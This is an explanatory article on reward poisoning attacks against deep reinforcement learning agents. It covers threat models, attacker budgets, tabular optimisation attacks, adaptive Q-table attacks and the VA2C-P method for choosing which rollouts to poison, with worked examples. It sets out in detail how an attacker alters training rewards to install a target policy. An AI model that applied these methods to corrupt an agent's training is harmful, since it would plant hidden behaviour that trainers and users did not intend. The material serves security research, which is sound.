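# Reward poisoning attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

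## What is a reward poisoning attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number after each action (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In a reward poisoning attack, someone other than the trainer alters some of the rewards during training, before the agent learns from them, and the agent ends up with a behaviour that the true rewards would not have produced. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, whereas simpler methods use a table with one row for each situation.

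Researchers first worked the attack out for problems small enough for such a table. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) then extended it to neural-network agents that learn a policy directly. They believed their method, VA2C-P, to be the first practical one of its kind. Researchers are still studying which environments an attacker can poison easily and which ones resist, as in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Most experiments on deep agents use simulators, such as CartPole, where the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, or the simulated robots of MuJoCo, a physics engine.

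### Rewards, returns and values

The standard mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function, a probability distribution for the first state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, earlier history doesn't change the transition probabilities. In CartPole, the state is the position and speed of the cart and of the pole, the two actions push the cart left or right, and each step with the pole still up earns a reward of 1. An *observation* is what the agent sees of the state, which in many tasks is only part of it.

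A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The *state value* V(s) is the return that a policy earns on average from state s onwards. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to following the policy. The difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*, and it is positive when a is better than what the policy usually does in s. Action values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which s′ stands for the next state:

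$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

Because of this recursion, a false reward at one state also changes the values of the states that lead there. If the attacker lowers the reward, those values fall as well.

### How learners turn rewards into behaviour

A *learner* is the agent in training together with its learning algorithm. A *rollout* is the batch of states, actions and rewards that the learner collects before each update. (Sun and colleagues call this batch the "observation", which can be confusing.) The main families of deep learners differ in how they use the rewards in a rollout.

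*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy network directly. If θ stands for the network's parameters and α for the step size, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The update multiplies it by G_t, the return that followed the action, so a large positive return makes the action much more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The return is the only part of the formula that measures how good the behaviour was, so an attacker who controls the rewards can change what the agent learns without access to the network.

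*Actor-critic* methods keep the policy network (the actor) and add a second network that estimates values (the critic). According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the critic gives a better estimate of the advantage, and this estimate replaces the raw return. In the simplest version, it is r + γV(s′) − V(s). The reward is used twice, in the advantage that updates the actor and in the target for training the critic. A false reward therefore distorts the current update and also leaves an error in the critic, which is used to evaluate the next rollout.

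*Q-learning* estimates the action values of the best possible policy and, apart from some random exploration, takes the action with the highest estimate, so it needs no separate policy network. Its deep version, the deep Q-network (DQN), is trained to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on past steps drawn at random from a *replay buffer*. A false reward shifts the target for one action in one state, and training on that target also changes the network's estimates for states that look similar.

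Vanilla policy gradient and the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO are *on-policy*, meaning they learn only from the latest rollout. PPO makes a few updates with each rollout and then discards it, as *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) explains. DQN is *off-policy*, so it also learns from steps that older versions of its policy took. Some actor-critic methods are off-policy too, such as DDPG and SAC, which use a replay buffer. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the buffer keeps its contents across updates and drops the oldest entries only when it is full.

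A poisoned reward directly affects PPO in only one round of updates. After that, it influences training only through the changed networks and the different experience that the changed policy collects. DQN and SAC can sample the same reward many times, even long after the attack has ended, though each sample may consist mostly of clean steps.

### An example with two actions

The smallest case has a single state and two actions, with reward 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The learner holds a preference H for each action and turns preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

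$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{H_i}}{e^{H_1} + e^{H_2}}$$

Both preferences start at zero, so the policy is 50/50. The expected reward is π(1)r₁ + π(2)r₂, and its gradient with respect to the second preference is

$$\pi(1)\,\pi(2)\,(r_2 - r_1) = 0.25 \times (0 - 1) = -0.25$$

Gradient ascent lowers the second preference, and over many updates the learner settles on the first action, which is the better one. If an attacker subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the learner takes the first action, that reward becomes −1 and the gradient becomes 0.25 × (0 − (−1)) = +0.25. The learner then moves towards the worse action as fast as it would have moved towards the better one.

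The attacker did not change the second action's reward. Taking that action still earns 0 and changes neither preference. Taking the first action lowers the second preference by 0.5 before the attack and raises it by 0.5 afterward. The two actions are equally likely, so the average change in the second preference is −0.25 before the attack and +0.25 afterward.

The attacker has to subtract more than the true gap between the two rewards from the first action's reward, because subtracting exactly 1 makes the actions look equal and the expected gradient vanish. Subtracting 2 from both rewards achieves nothing, because the gap stays at 1. The average change the attacker makes also shrinks as the attack works. At the start the learner takes the first action half the time, so the attacker changes rewards by 1 per step on average. After one expected update with a step size of 1, the probability of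 the first action falls to about 38% and the average change to about 0.76. The adaptive target attack, which penalizes the agent for each departure from a chosen policy, also needs smaller changes on average over time for the same reason. In a task with many states, the attacker has to reverse the ordering of action values, which include later rewards, so the necessary change is much harder to calculate.

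### What the attacker sees, wants and knows

The attacker sits between the environment and the learner and reads the states, actions and rewards. In Sun and colleagues' set-up, it intercepts a whole rollout, chooses what to change, and passes on the altered version before the learner updates. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is impossible when the learner updates at every step, because it has already received the earlier rewards. Their attacker sees one step at a time and must decide immediately whether to alter that step's reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also assume step-by-step changes.

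An attacker can also poison parts of the agent's interaction with its environment other than the reward. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender system, where hiding or faking a user's click poisons the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age poisons the state, and slipping a false item into the list of recommendations poisons the action. Other attacks change the environment's transition rule, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. Pure reward poisoning changes only the reward and leaves the states, actions and transition rule intact.

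An *untargeted* attack aims only to lower the agent's true return, while a *targeted* attack aims to teach the agent a *target policy*, in which the attacker specifies an action for every state. Sun and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are usually harder for an attacker who does not know the environment, because the attacker must first discover what bad behaviour looks like and then teach it. Xu, Zeng and Singh avoid much of this difficulty by teaching the agent a policy picked at random, reasoning that random behaviour usually scores badly. Xu and Singh (2023) point out in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a target policy can earn a high return and still include behaviour that the attacker wants and the trainer does not, which makes it harder to notice.

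Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" attackers differently, so two results labelled "black-box" may rest on quite different assumptions. Many of the earlier attacks on tabular problems assume an attacker who knows the learner and has complete knowledge of the environment. For Sun and colleagues, a white-box attacker does not know the environment but knows the learner's algorithm and current parameters, so it can copy the learner and test a false reward before using it. Their black-box attacker does not know the parameters, but it still knows which algorithm is running and can train an imitation on the same data. Xu, Zeng and Singh use "black-box" more strictly, for an attacker that does not know the algorithm, the parameters or the transition rule, and lacks the memory and computing power to learn much from past steps. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker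 who knows the environment, while their black-box attacker has to estimate a model of it.

### Poisoning and test-time attacks

Much of the work on attacking deep agents concerns fooling a policy after training has finished, rather than reward poisoning. In a *test-time* or *evasion* attack, the adversary perturbs what the agent sees, for instance by slightly changing the pixels of a game screen, so that the network picks a bad action. The network's parameters don't change, and the agent behaves normally again once the perturbation stops. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides attacks on neural networks into training-phase and inference-phase attacks.

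Poisoning changes the agent's parameters. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse learning to find cheese in a maze where someone has added an extra piece. If the extra piece is removed after training, the mouse still heads for the spot. Their example changes the environment, but false rewards have the same lasting effect. A trained policy doesn't take rewards as input, so corrupting them at test time has no effect. Observations, however, can be attacked during both training and testing. A *backdoor* involves both phases, because the attacker plants it during training and it shows only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the agent's observations.

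### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could simply swap the reward function for another one, and the learner would dutifully optimise the replacement. The interesting question is how little change is enough, partly because large changes are easier to detect. Researchers limit the attacker in several ways:

- The *poisoned-rollout budget* is the number of rollouts that the attacker may alter during training.
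- The *per-rollout power* is the largest total change allowed to one rollout.
- The *per-step cap* is the largest change allowed to a single reward.
- The *number of corrupted steps* counts the altered rewards and ignores their size.
- The *total perturbation* adds up the absolute size of every change over the whole of training.

Unfortunately the same letters recur with different meanings.

| Work | C | ε | Other limits |
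|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | number of poisoned rollouts | per-rollout power | none |
| Xu and colleagues | number of corrupted steps | how far a learned policy may fall short of the best one | B, per-step cap; E, cap on the total change in one episode |
| Xu and Singh | total perturbation | mismatch (a measure of success, defined below) | B, per-step cap |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | total perturbation | margin by which the target action must beat the others | a bound on the size of the false reward parameters |

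Suppose that training lasts 100,000 steps, split into 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps each, and the attacker subtracts 3 from five rewards in each rollout. Then C is 1,000 as Sun and colleagues define it, 5,000 as Xu, Zeng and Singh define it, and 15,000 as Xu and Singh define it. Xu and Singh often divide C by the number of steps, which gives 0.15 here.

Sun and colleagues calculate the per-rollout power for rewards by dividing the Euclidean length of the vector of changes by the square root of the number of rewards, which gives the root-mean-square change. In the example above, the power is √(5 × 9 / 100), or about 0.67. This measure puts no separate cap on the change to any one reward. A rollout in their A2C experiments has 80 steps, so a power of 1 lets the attacker change every reward by 1, or change one reward by almost 9 and leave the other 79 alone. This matters when comparing the attack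 with one under a per-step cap.

The size of a reward change is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the task's rewards. When Xu and Singh compare attacks under a fixed budget, they cap each change at 3 in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, and at 50 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Xu, Zeng and Singh base the cap on the task. They divide the gap in total reward between the best and worst possible episodes by the maximum episode length, and set the cap above that figure because a smaller cap may leave every attack unable to affect learning. The two-action example has the same threshold. They also keep the total change within an episode below the gap between best and worst, and corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of the steps. In these experiments, a "limited budget" therefore means few changes, each large compared with an ordinary reward.

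Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study how the amount of poisoning an attack needs grows with the length of training. They call an environment attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total amount of poisoning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. Their theorem covers linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, but a deep agent's environment is usually not a linear MDP.

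### Measures of success

The *true return* is what the agent earns under the real reward function, not the poisoned one. It is the natural measure for an untargeted attack. Sun and colleagues report the average reward per episode. Xu, Zeng and Singh test the policy after every training epoch and report the best result, which is a demanding standard for the attacker because a single good policy early in training counts against the attack. For a targeted attack, the true return can be misleading. One of Xu and Singh's target policies for HalfCheetah earns 12,766 per episode, so an agent would still appear to perform well if an attack installed that policy perfectly.

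The *share of target actions* is the proportion of the learner's actions that match the target policy. Sun and colleagues use it for CartPole and LunarLander, with "always go right" as the target. It works when there are a handful of discrete actions, but not when an action is a set of continuous motor forces, because an exact match then almost never occurs.

Xu and Singh therefore use the *mismatch*, the average distance between the action taken and the target action over all T training steps:

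$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t, \pi^{\dagger}(s_t)\big)$$

Here π† is the target policy. For discrete actions, the distance d is 0 if the agent's action matches the target action and 1 if it differs, so a mismatch of 0.10 means that 90% of the agent's actions are target actions. For continuous actions, d is the distance between the two actions divided by the largest possible distance. For example, if a force can range from −1 to 1, the target is 0.5 and the agent applies 0.3, then d is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

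They measure during training because learning algorithms do not specify which policy is the final one, and practitioners choose it by their own criteria. But the average includes the early, mostly exploratory steps, so even a successful attack rarely brings it close to zero. It also gives little evidence of whether the behaviour would survive a long stretch of unpoisoned rewards afterwards.

A mismatch should also be compared with a baseline, because an unattacked agent will agree with the target some of the time. In Xu and Singh's clean runs against randomly generated target policies, the mismatch was 0.53 in CartPole and 0.31 in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. A mismatch of 0.30 under attack would therefore be a real effect in CartPole but almost no effect in Walker2d.

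## Why do attacks built for small tabular problems not carry over directly?

In a task with many states, the attacker has to make the target action look best in every state. For tasks with up to about a hundred states, researchers did this by writing the whole task down as a table and computing the poison from it. Nearly every step of these methods uses the table, but most tasks that deep agents learn can't be written down this way.

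### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, assume an attacker who knows the environment completely, including its transition probabilities. The attacker chooses a target policy π† and looks for false rewards that make it the best policy by a margin ε:

$$\rho(\pi^\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi$$

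Here ρ(π) is π's long-run average reward per step under the false rewards. Of the reward functions that meet this condition, the attacker wants the one closest to the true rewards.

Written this way, the problem has one constraint for every policy other than the target. A deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| − 1 constraints, or 1,048,575 with ten states and four actions. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with its *neighbours*, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. This works because changing the action in a single state can always improve a policy that isn't optimal. The number of constraints falls to |S|(|A| − 1), which is 30 in the ten-state problem.

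Even the shorter list is too long to build for a game that the agent sees as pixels. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input size for Atari agents, has 256^7056 possible versions, a number with about 17,000 digits. Most of those images never appear in play, so it is fairer to count the possible states of the console's memory. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which can be in 2^1024 states, or about 10^308. Pong has six actions, so the list would have roughly 10^309 entries. The game can reach only a small part of these states, but the attacker would still have to enumerate that part.

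The calculation is quick for small problems. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards it collects, and each weight is the share of time that the policy spends in a state. False rewards don't change how the environment moves between states, so the weights stay fixed and every constraint is a linear inequality in the rewards. A solution always exists. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an extended version of the paper, reports that the calculation took 0.02 seconds for a row of 10 states with two actions each and 0.61 seconds for a row of 100.

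The solution is especially simple if the attacker leaves the rewards of target actions alone and only lowers the others. Lowering the reward for action a in state s by x lowers the neighbour's average reward by μ(s) · x, where μ(s) is the share of time that this neighbour spends in s. Neither the target policy nor any other neighbour takes a in s, so their scores don't move. The smallest sufficient reduction, with both scores measured under the true rewards, is therefore

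$$x(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho(\text{neighbour}) - \rho(\pi^\dagger) + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the neighbour earns 0.3 per step, the target policy earns 0.2, the margin is 0.1, and the neighbour spends a tenth of its time in s. The attacker must then lower that reward by (0.1 + 0.1)/0.1 = 2.

On paper, this restriction requires larger reward changes because the attacker has fewer rewards to adjust, but it reduces the total change needed against an agent that is still learning. In the two-action example, adding 2 to the second action's reward would have led the learner to the same policy as subtracting 2 from the first. But the attacker would then have had to alter the reward at almost every step, instead of less and less often as the learner stopped choosing the first action.

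### Why the learner follows the false rewards

The attacker doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. It passes on rewards from the false function and relies on the learner to be good at its job. Under the false rewards every departure from the target policy costs the learner something, and a no-regret learner can lose only so much. For such learners, Rakhsha and colleagues derive a bound on the expected mismatch over T steps:

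$$\text{mismatch} \le \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\, T}\Big(\text{regret}(T) + 2\max_s |V(s)|\Big)$$

The regret is the learner's total shortfall under the false rewards, and μ_max is the largest value of μ(s) for any neighbour. If the margin is 0.1, μ_max is 0.5, the regret after 100,000 steps is 1,000 and the state values are small, the learner departs from the target on at most about 5% of steps. A better learner has lower regret and follows the target more closely.

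They tested the attack in two environments, the larger of which had nine states. The smaller was a chain of four states, in which the agent could go left or right and the target policy was always to go right. The learner used UCRL, an algorithm with a proven bound on its regret. It adopted the target policy, and the attacker's average cost per step shrank towards zero when the attacker altered rewards only for non-target actions. When the attacker could alter any reward, the total cost grew in proportion to time. In the extended version, they repeated the test with a Q-learner that explored at a constant rate. The mismatch between its actions and the target policy levelled off, because the learner never stopped trying other actions.

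### An attacker who reads the learner's table

A fixed false reward function ignores what the learner has learned so far. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker use that information. Their learner runs ordinary Q-learning with a table of action values, and the attacker knows the environment, the algorithm and the current contents of the table. At each step the attacker adds δ to the reward, within a per-step cap Δ, before the learner makes its update:

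$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Since the attacker knows this rule, it can compute the exact effect of each δ. Suppose the table holds 0.2 for the target action, and the learner has just taken the other action, whose value would be 0.6 after a clean update. With a step size α of 0.9, a δ of about −0.46 lowers that value to 0.19, so the learner prefers the target action after a single visit. If the size of δ were capped at 0.1, the value would fall only to 0.51, and the learner would still prefer the other action.

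The learner's next Q-table depends only on its current Q-table, its latest step and the attacker's choice of δ. This makes the attack a Markov decision process in which the state is the learner's latest step plus its whole Q-table, the action is δ, and the penalty is 1 for every step at which the table doesn't yet produce the target policy. The attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to choose δ.

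Zhang and colleagues compared this *adaptive* attack with *non-adaptive* ones, in which δ depends only on the latest state, action and next state. One of their environments is a five-state chain, where each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal at the right end gives 1, and the learner starts beside the goal. The target policy is to go right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where the agent must bump into the wall. It is hard to get the learner to the leftmost state, because under the target policy it moves left only when it explores, which happens once in 20 steps at an exploration rate of 0.1. Each extra state multiplies the expected wait by about 19. A non-adaptive attack cannot avoid that wait, so the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states.

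The hand-built Fast Adaptive Attack uses false rewards to lead the learner to the leftmost state first, instead of waiting for it to get there. It teaches the target action in that state and then works back towards the start. In grid worlds, the attack cost provably grows only polynomially, provided that the target policy specifies actions in few states and the cap on reward changes is high enough never to limit the attack.

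The size of the cap decides whether any of this helps:

| Attack on the five-state chain | Per-step cap | Steps without the target policy, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built non-adaptive attack | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack improved by deep reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The caps differ between the first row and the others, but a larger cap improved the non-adaptive attacks only slightly. At a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. A cap of 1 is generous here, since it equals the reward for reaching the goal and is ten times the penalty for a move. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attacker can keep the target policy in place with a cap below about 0.007, because the false rewards can't change the action values enough to reorder them.

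The improved attack came from TD3, a deep actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. TD3 alone never achieved all the target actions in any of the four test problems, probably because its random exploration rarely found the few states that mattered. It did much better when it started from the hand-built Fast Adaptive Attack. On a 10 × 10 grid, the resulting attack made the agent learn one target policy in about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack alone.

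They also tried an untargeted version on a deep agent, a DQN that had already learned to balance the pole in CartPole and was still training. Its performance collapsed much faster under the TD3 attack than under a baseline that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. The framework can therefore work against a neural network, but only with simplification. The attack's state now has to include the network's parameters and the replay buffer, so they froze every layer except the last to make it smaller. For example, a CartPole network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,610 parameters, 130 of them in the last layer, whereas the Q-table for the five-state chain has about ten entries. The attacker also still had full access to the learner.

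### Continuous states

Xu and colleagues regard the complexity of deep tasks as the biggest obstacle, because the tabular attack problem grows with the number of states and actions, and in most control tasks both are infinite. Dividing a continuous state space into cells makes the number of states finite, but that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. CartPole's state has four variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. HalfCheetah's state has 17, so even ten intervals each would give 10^17 cells.

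The formula for the smallest reduction also fails in a continuous space, because it divides by μ(s), the share of time that a policy spends in a single state, which is zero there. The reduction becomes large even before μ(s) reaches zero, because the margin ε alone contributes ε/μ(s). With a margin of 0.1, this term is 1 for a state that takes up a tenth of the time and 100 for one that takes up a thousandth. The attacker can choose a smaller margin, but the bound on the mismatch gets looser as ε falls. Comparing a policy with its neighbours also stops making sense, because changing a policy at one point of a continuous space has no effect on its average reward.

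### Unknown dynamics

The tabular attacker uses the transition probabilities to calculate how often each policy visits each state. Someone attacking a deep agent rarely knows these probabilities. The attacker could estimate them by interacting with the environment itself, but Sun and colleagues point out that this can be unrealistically expensive, for instance in market making, where an agent trades by continually quoting prices to buy and sell. Their attacker therefore learns only from the experience the agent collects.

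Attacks on small problems can succeed without prior knowledge of the environment or the learners. *U2*, the attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), starts with none and observes only the learners' actions. It requires a sequence of no-regret learners rather than a single learner. It provably performs almost as well as the best attack with full knowledge. However, Xu and colleagues list it among the attacks that can need at least as much computation as the learner, and a guarantee for no-regret learners is of little use for PPO or SAC, which have no comparable guarantee in the environments where people use them.

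### Rollouts that don't exist yet

An attacker poisoning a stored dataset can examine all of it first, but an attacker on an agent in training must decide how to change the current rollout before the next one exists, and that change affects what the next one contains. Sun and colleagues define the ideal attack as the one that minimises the attacker's loss over all remaining updates, and explain why nobody can solve for it directly. The future rollouts are unknown, and predicting them would require the dynamics. The attacker can poison only a limited number of rollouts, and choosing which ones is a type of problem that is generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Choosing 30 rollouts out of 100 already allows about 3 × 10^25 combinations. The problem is also non-convex, because the attacker minimises its loss while the learner maximises its own objective.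 VA2C-P instead looks only one update ahead and decides whether to poison each rollout as it arrives.

### Data that depend on the policy

In reinforcement learning, a false reward changes the agent's actions, which determine what it sees next, whereas a false label in supervised learning doesn't change which example comes next. Sun and colleagues describe a case where this makes an attack backfire. An attacker that wants to lower the agent's total reward sees that action a₁ in state s₁ gives a smaller reward than a₀, so it lures the agent into choosing a₁. But a₁ eventually leads to a state s₁₀ with a much higher reward. If, say, a₀ gives 2 and leads to no large reward later, while a₁ gives 1 and leads to a state that gives 100, the attacker has used its budget to raise the agent's total reward.

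A tabular attacker would anticipate this because the action value of a₁ includes the reward at s₁₀, but an attacker who sees only immediate rewards would not. The same problem appeared in the experiments, where random reward changes sometimes helped the learner.

A targeted attack can also block its own progress by teaching target actions in the wrong order. In the chain environment of Zhang and colleagues, for example, if the attacker first teaches the agent to go right in the second state from the left, an agent that doesn't explore can't reach the leftmost state unless the attacker undoes that work. The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids this by starting with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point, but to find that state the attacker needs to know how the environment's states connect.

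### Updates that spill over

In a table, each update changes only one entry, so the attacker can calculate δ exactly, and a target action stays in place once the Fast Adaptive Attack has taught it. In a neural network, each update also changes the outputs for similar states.

In a linear model, changing an action's value in one state can also change it in others. Suppose the value is w · x, where w holds the parameters and x lists the state's features, and two states have features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A training step that lowers the value in the first state by 1 changes w by (−1, 0), so the value in the second state falls by 0.8. If the attacker had already taught the desired behaviour in the second state, this might undo it. The spillover can also help the attacker, since a few poisoned steps may teach the target action in many states that the agent has never visited. The attacker therefore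 can't treat each state separately, as in the tabular solution, and in a deep network the size of the spillover changes during training.

### The cost of computing the attack

Solving the equations for a hundred states takes under a second, but the adaptive attack needs far more computation. Zhang and colleagues trained TD3 for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps to find attacks. That is 5 million steps, 50 times as many as the 100,000 over which they then tested the attacks on learners. This training also requires a simulator of both the environment and the learner. Simulating a tabular learner is practical because each step changes one number, but with a deep agent, each simulated run would mean training another neural network.

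VA2C-P must imitate the learner's updates, though it doesn't simulate whole training runs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that its computational burden is relatively high, and Xu and colleagues say it needs more computing power than the learner it targets.

### What survives the move

The central idea, which also applies without a table, is that any competent learner will move towards the target policy if that policy is optimal under the false rewards. The attacker need not know how the learner works. Xu and colleagues keep this idea in the adversarial MDP attack, which replaces the true reward function with one fixed false function throughout training. To the learner, this is an ordinary environment with unchanging rules. In place of a proven limit on regret, they assume that in any such environment the learner will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy and take nearly optimal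 actions on most steps. They have to assume this because no theory guarantees it for deep learners.

The practice of altering rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy also carries over, as in the adaptive target attack. Without the table, however, the attacker cannot compute the smallest reward changes that will work or check in advance that they make the target policy the best one. It has to estimate how large the changes should be, then observe the agent's behaviour to see whether they were enough.

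## How does an attacker choose which rollouts to poison?

An attacker who can alter only some of the rollouts should alter the ones where the same effort changes the learner most. VA2C-P looks for them by testing its poison on a copy of the learner before each real update. It uses the poison only if the copy's policy changes more than it did in most earlier tests.

### The full problem

Suppose training consists of K rollouts and the attacker has reached rollout k. Sun and colleagues write the ideal attack as a choice of false rewards for this rollout and all later ones:

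$$\min_{\check r_k,\dots,\check r_K}\; \sum_{j=k}^{K} \lambda_j\, L_A(\check\pi_{j+1})$$

The check marks denote poisoned quantities. L_A is the attacker's loss, which is the learner's true return in an untargeted attack and the distance to the target policy in a targeted one. The weights λ express how much the attacker cares about the policy after each update. An attacker interested only in the final policy would set every weight but the last to zero. Sun and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the policies after each update count equally.

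The attacker is limited to C poisoned rollouts and a power of ε per rollout. Each policy must also be the one the learner's algorithm produces from the previous policy and the altered rollout, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. To score a single plan at rollout 400 of 1,000, the attacker would have to run about 600 updates, each on a rollout generated by the previous policy. It can't generate those rollouts without knowing the dynamics, and choosing the best C of them to poison is itself a hard problem.

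VA2C-P therefore splits the problem into when to attack and how to attack, and solves the second part only for the next update. Sun and colleagues prove that a series of these one-step solutions always satisfies the constraints of the full problem but may not be the best solution. It can be the best only if the poison's effects on the next policy's return and on later returns are aligned. The attacker can check this condition only after the later rollouts exist. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and deterministic policies.

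### Policy discrepancy and the stability radius

To decide when to attack, the attacker compares two policies: π′, which the learner would reach from the clean rollout, and π̌′, which it would reach from the poisoned one. The *policy discrepancy* is the distance between them in the state where they differ most:

$$d^{\max}(\pi',\check\pi') = \max_s\, d\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\, \check\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

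Any measure of distance between probability distributions can serve as d. With *total variation*, the distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. If an agent can only go left or right in some state, and its chance of going left is 62% after the clean update and 52% after the poisoned one, the distance in that state is 0.10.

The *stability radius* of an update is the smallest per-rollout power that can push the discrepancy above a threshold δ. Here δ is a change in the policy, whereas in the tabular attacks it was a change in reward. An update with a small radius is vulnerable. The radius depends on the learning algorithm, the current policy, the clean rollout and whether the attacker alters rewards, states or actions. Sun and colleagues also define an environment's radius as the minimum over all policies and rollouts.

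The two-action learner, with rewards of 1 and 0, shows how much the radius can vary. Suppose it averages its update over ten steps, with a step size of 1 and δ = 0.1.

| Policy before the update | Actions in the rollout | Stability radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50% first action | five of each | 0.41 |
| 95% first action | ten first | 12.7 |
| 95% first action | nine first, one second | 2.1 |

The policy gradient multiplies each reward by a term that is small for actions the learner almost always takes and large for actions it rarely takes. This is why the radius is so large in the second row. In the third row, a single exploratory step makes the radius six times smaller, and the attacker's best poison puts nearly all of the change on that step's reward. Rollouts from the same policy can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to poison, so it is worthwhile for the attacker to choose among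 them.

### The selection loop

For each rollout, VA2C-P goes through these steps:

1. Copy the learner's current parameters, or use the imitation if the attacker is black-box.
2. Run the learner's update on the clean rollout.
3. Compute a poison within the power ε and run the update again on the poisoned rollout.
4. Measure the discrepancy between the two resulting policies and add it to a list of all the discrepancies so far.
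5. Send the poisoned rollout if its discrepancy is at or above the (1 − (C − c)/(K − k)) quantile of the list, and the clean one otherwise.

Here c is the number of rollouts that the attacker has already poisoned, so the fraction is the remaining budget divided by the remaining rollouts. With K = 1,000, C = 300, k = 400 and c = 100, it is 200/600, or one third. The attacker poisons the rollout if its discrepancy is in the top third of those seen so far. The rule becomes stricter when the attacker has spent quickly and looser when it has saved:

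| Rollout k | Poisoned so far (c) | Budget left / rollouts left | Required rank of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 200/600 | top third |
| 400 | 180 | 120/600 | top fifth |
| 700 | 100 | 200/300 | top two thirds |
| 800 | 100 | 200/200 | any |

The attacker uses a quantile instead of a fixed threshold δ because it can't know in advance which threshold would select exactly C rollouts. The rule works best if future discrepancies resemble past ones, which may not be the case during training. If every discrepancy were larger than all those before it, the attacker would use up its whole budget on the first 300 rollouts. If every one were smaller, it would poison the first rollout, which has no earlier ones to be compared with, and then wait until about rollout 700. Real training runs should fall between these extremes, but a steady drift in either direction would still distort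 the choice.

Instead of computing the stability radius, VA2C-P checks whether a poison of power ε moves the policy by more than δ. If it does, the radius is at most ε. If it doesn't, the radius could still be below ε, because VA2C-P optimizes the poison for the attacker's goal rather than for the largest policy change. The detailed algorithm also averages the discrepancy over the states in the rollout, because taking the maximum over all states would be impractical in a continuous space.

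The loop takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to compute a poison for every rollout, including the 700 that it leaves alone in this example. Xu and Singh ran their adaptive target attack, which doesn't simulate the learner's updates, in Sun and colleagues' code under the same limits. They found that it was about 50 times faster than VA2C-P and about as efficient. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, since VA2C-P had white-box access and their attack, designed for a different constraint, had to be modified.

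### How much one poisoned update can cost the learner

If the attacker's power is below the stability radius for a threshold δ, Sun and colleagues prove that one poisoned update can lower the return by at most

$$\frac{4\delta^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}|A(s,a)| \;+\; 2\delta\sum_s g(s)\,\max_a|A(s,a)|$$

A is the advantage under the clean next policy, and g(s) is that policy's discounted number of visits to state s. The bound uses total variation as the distance.

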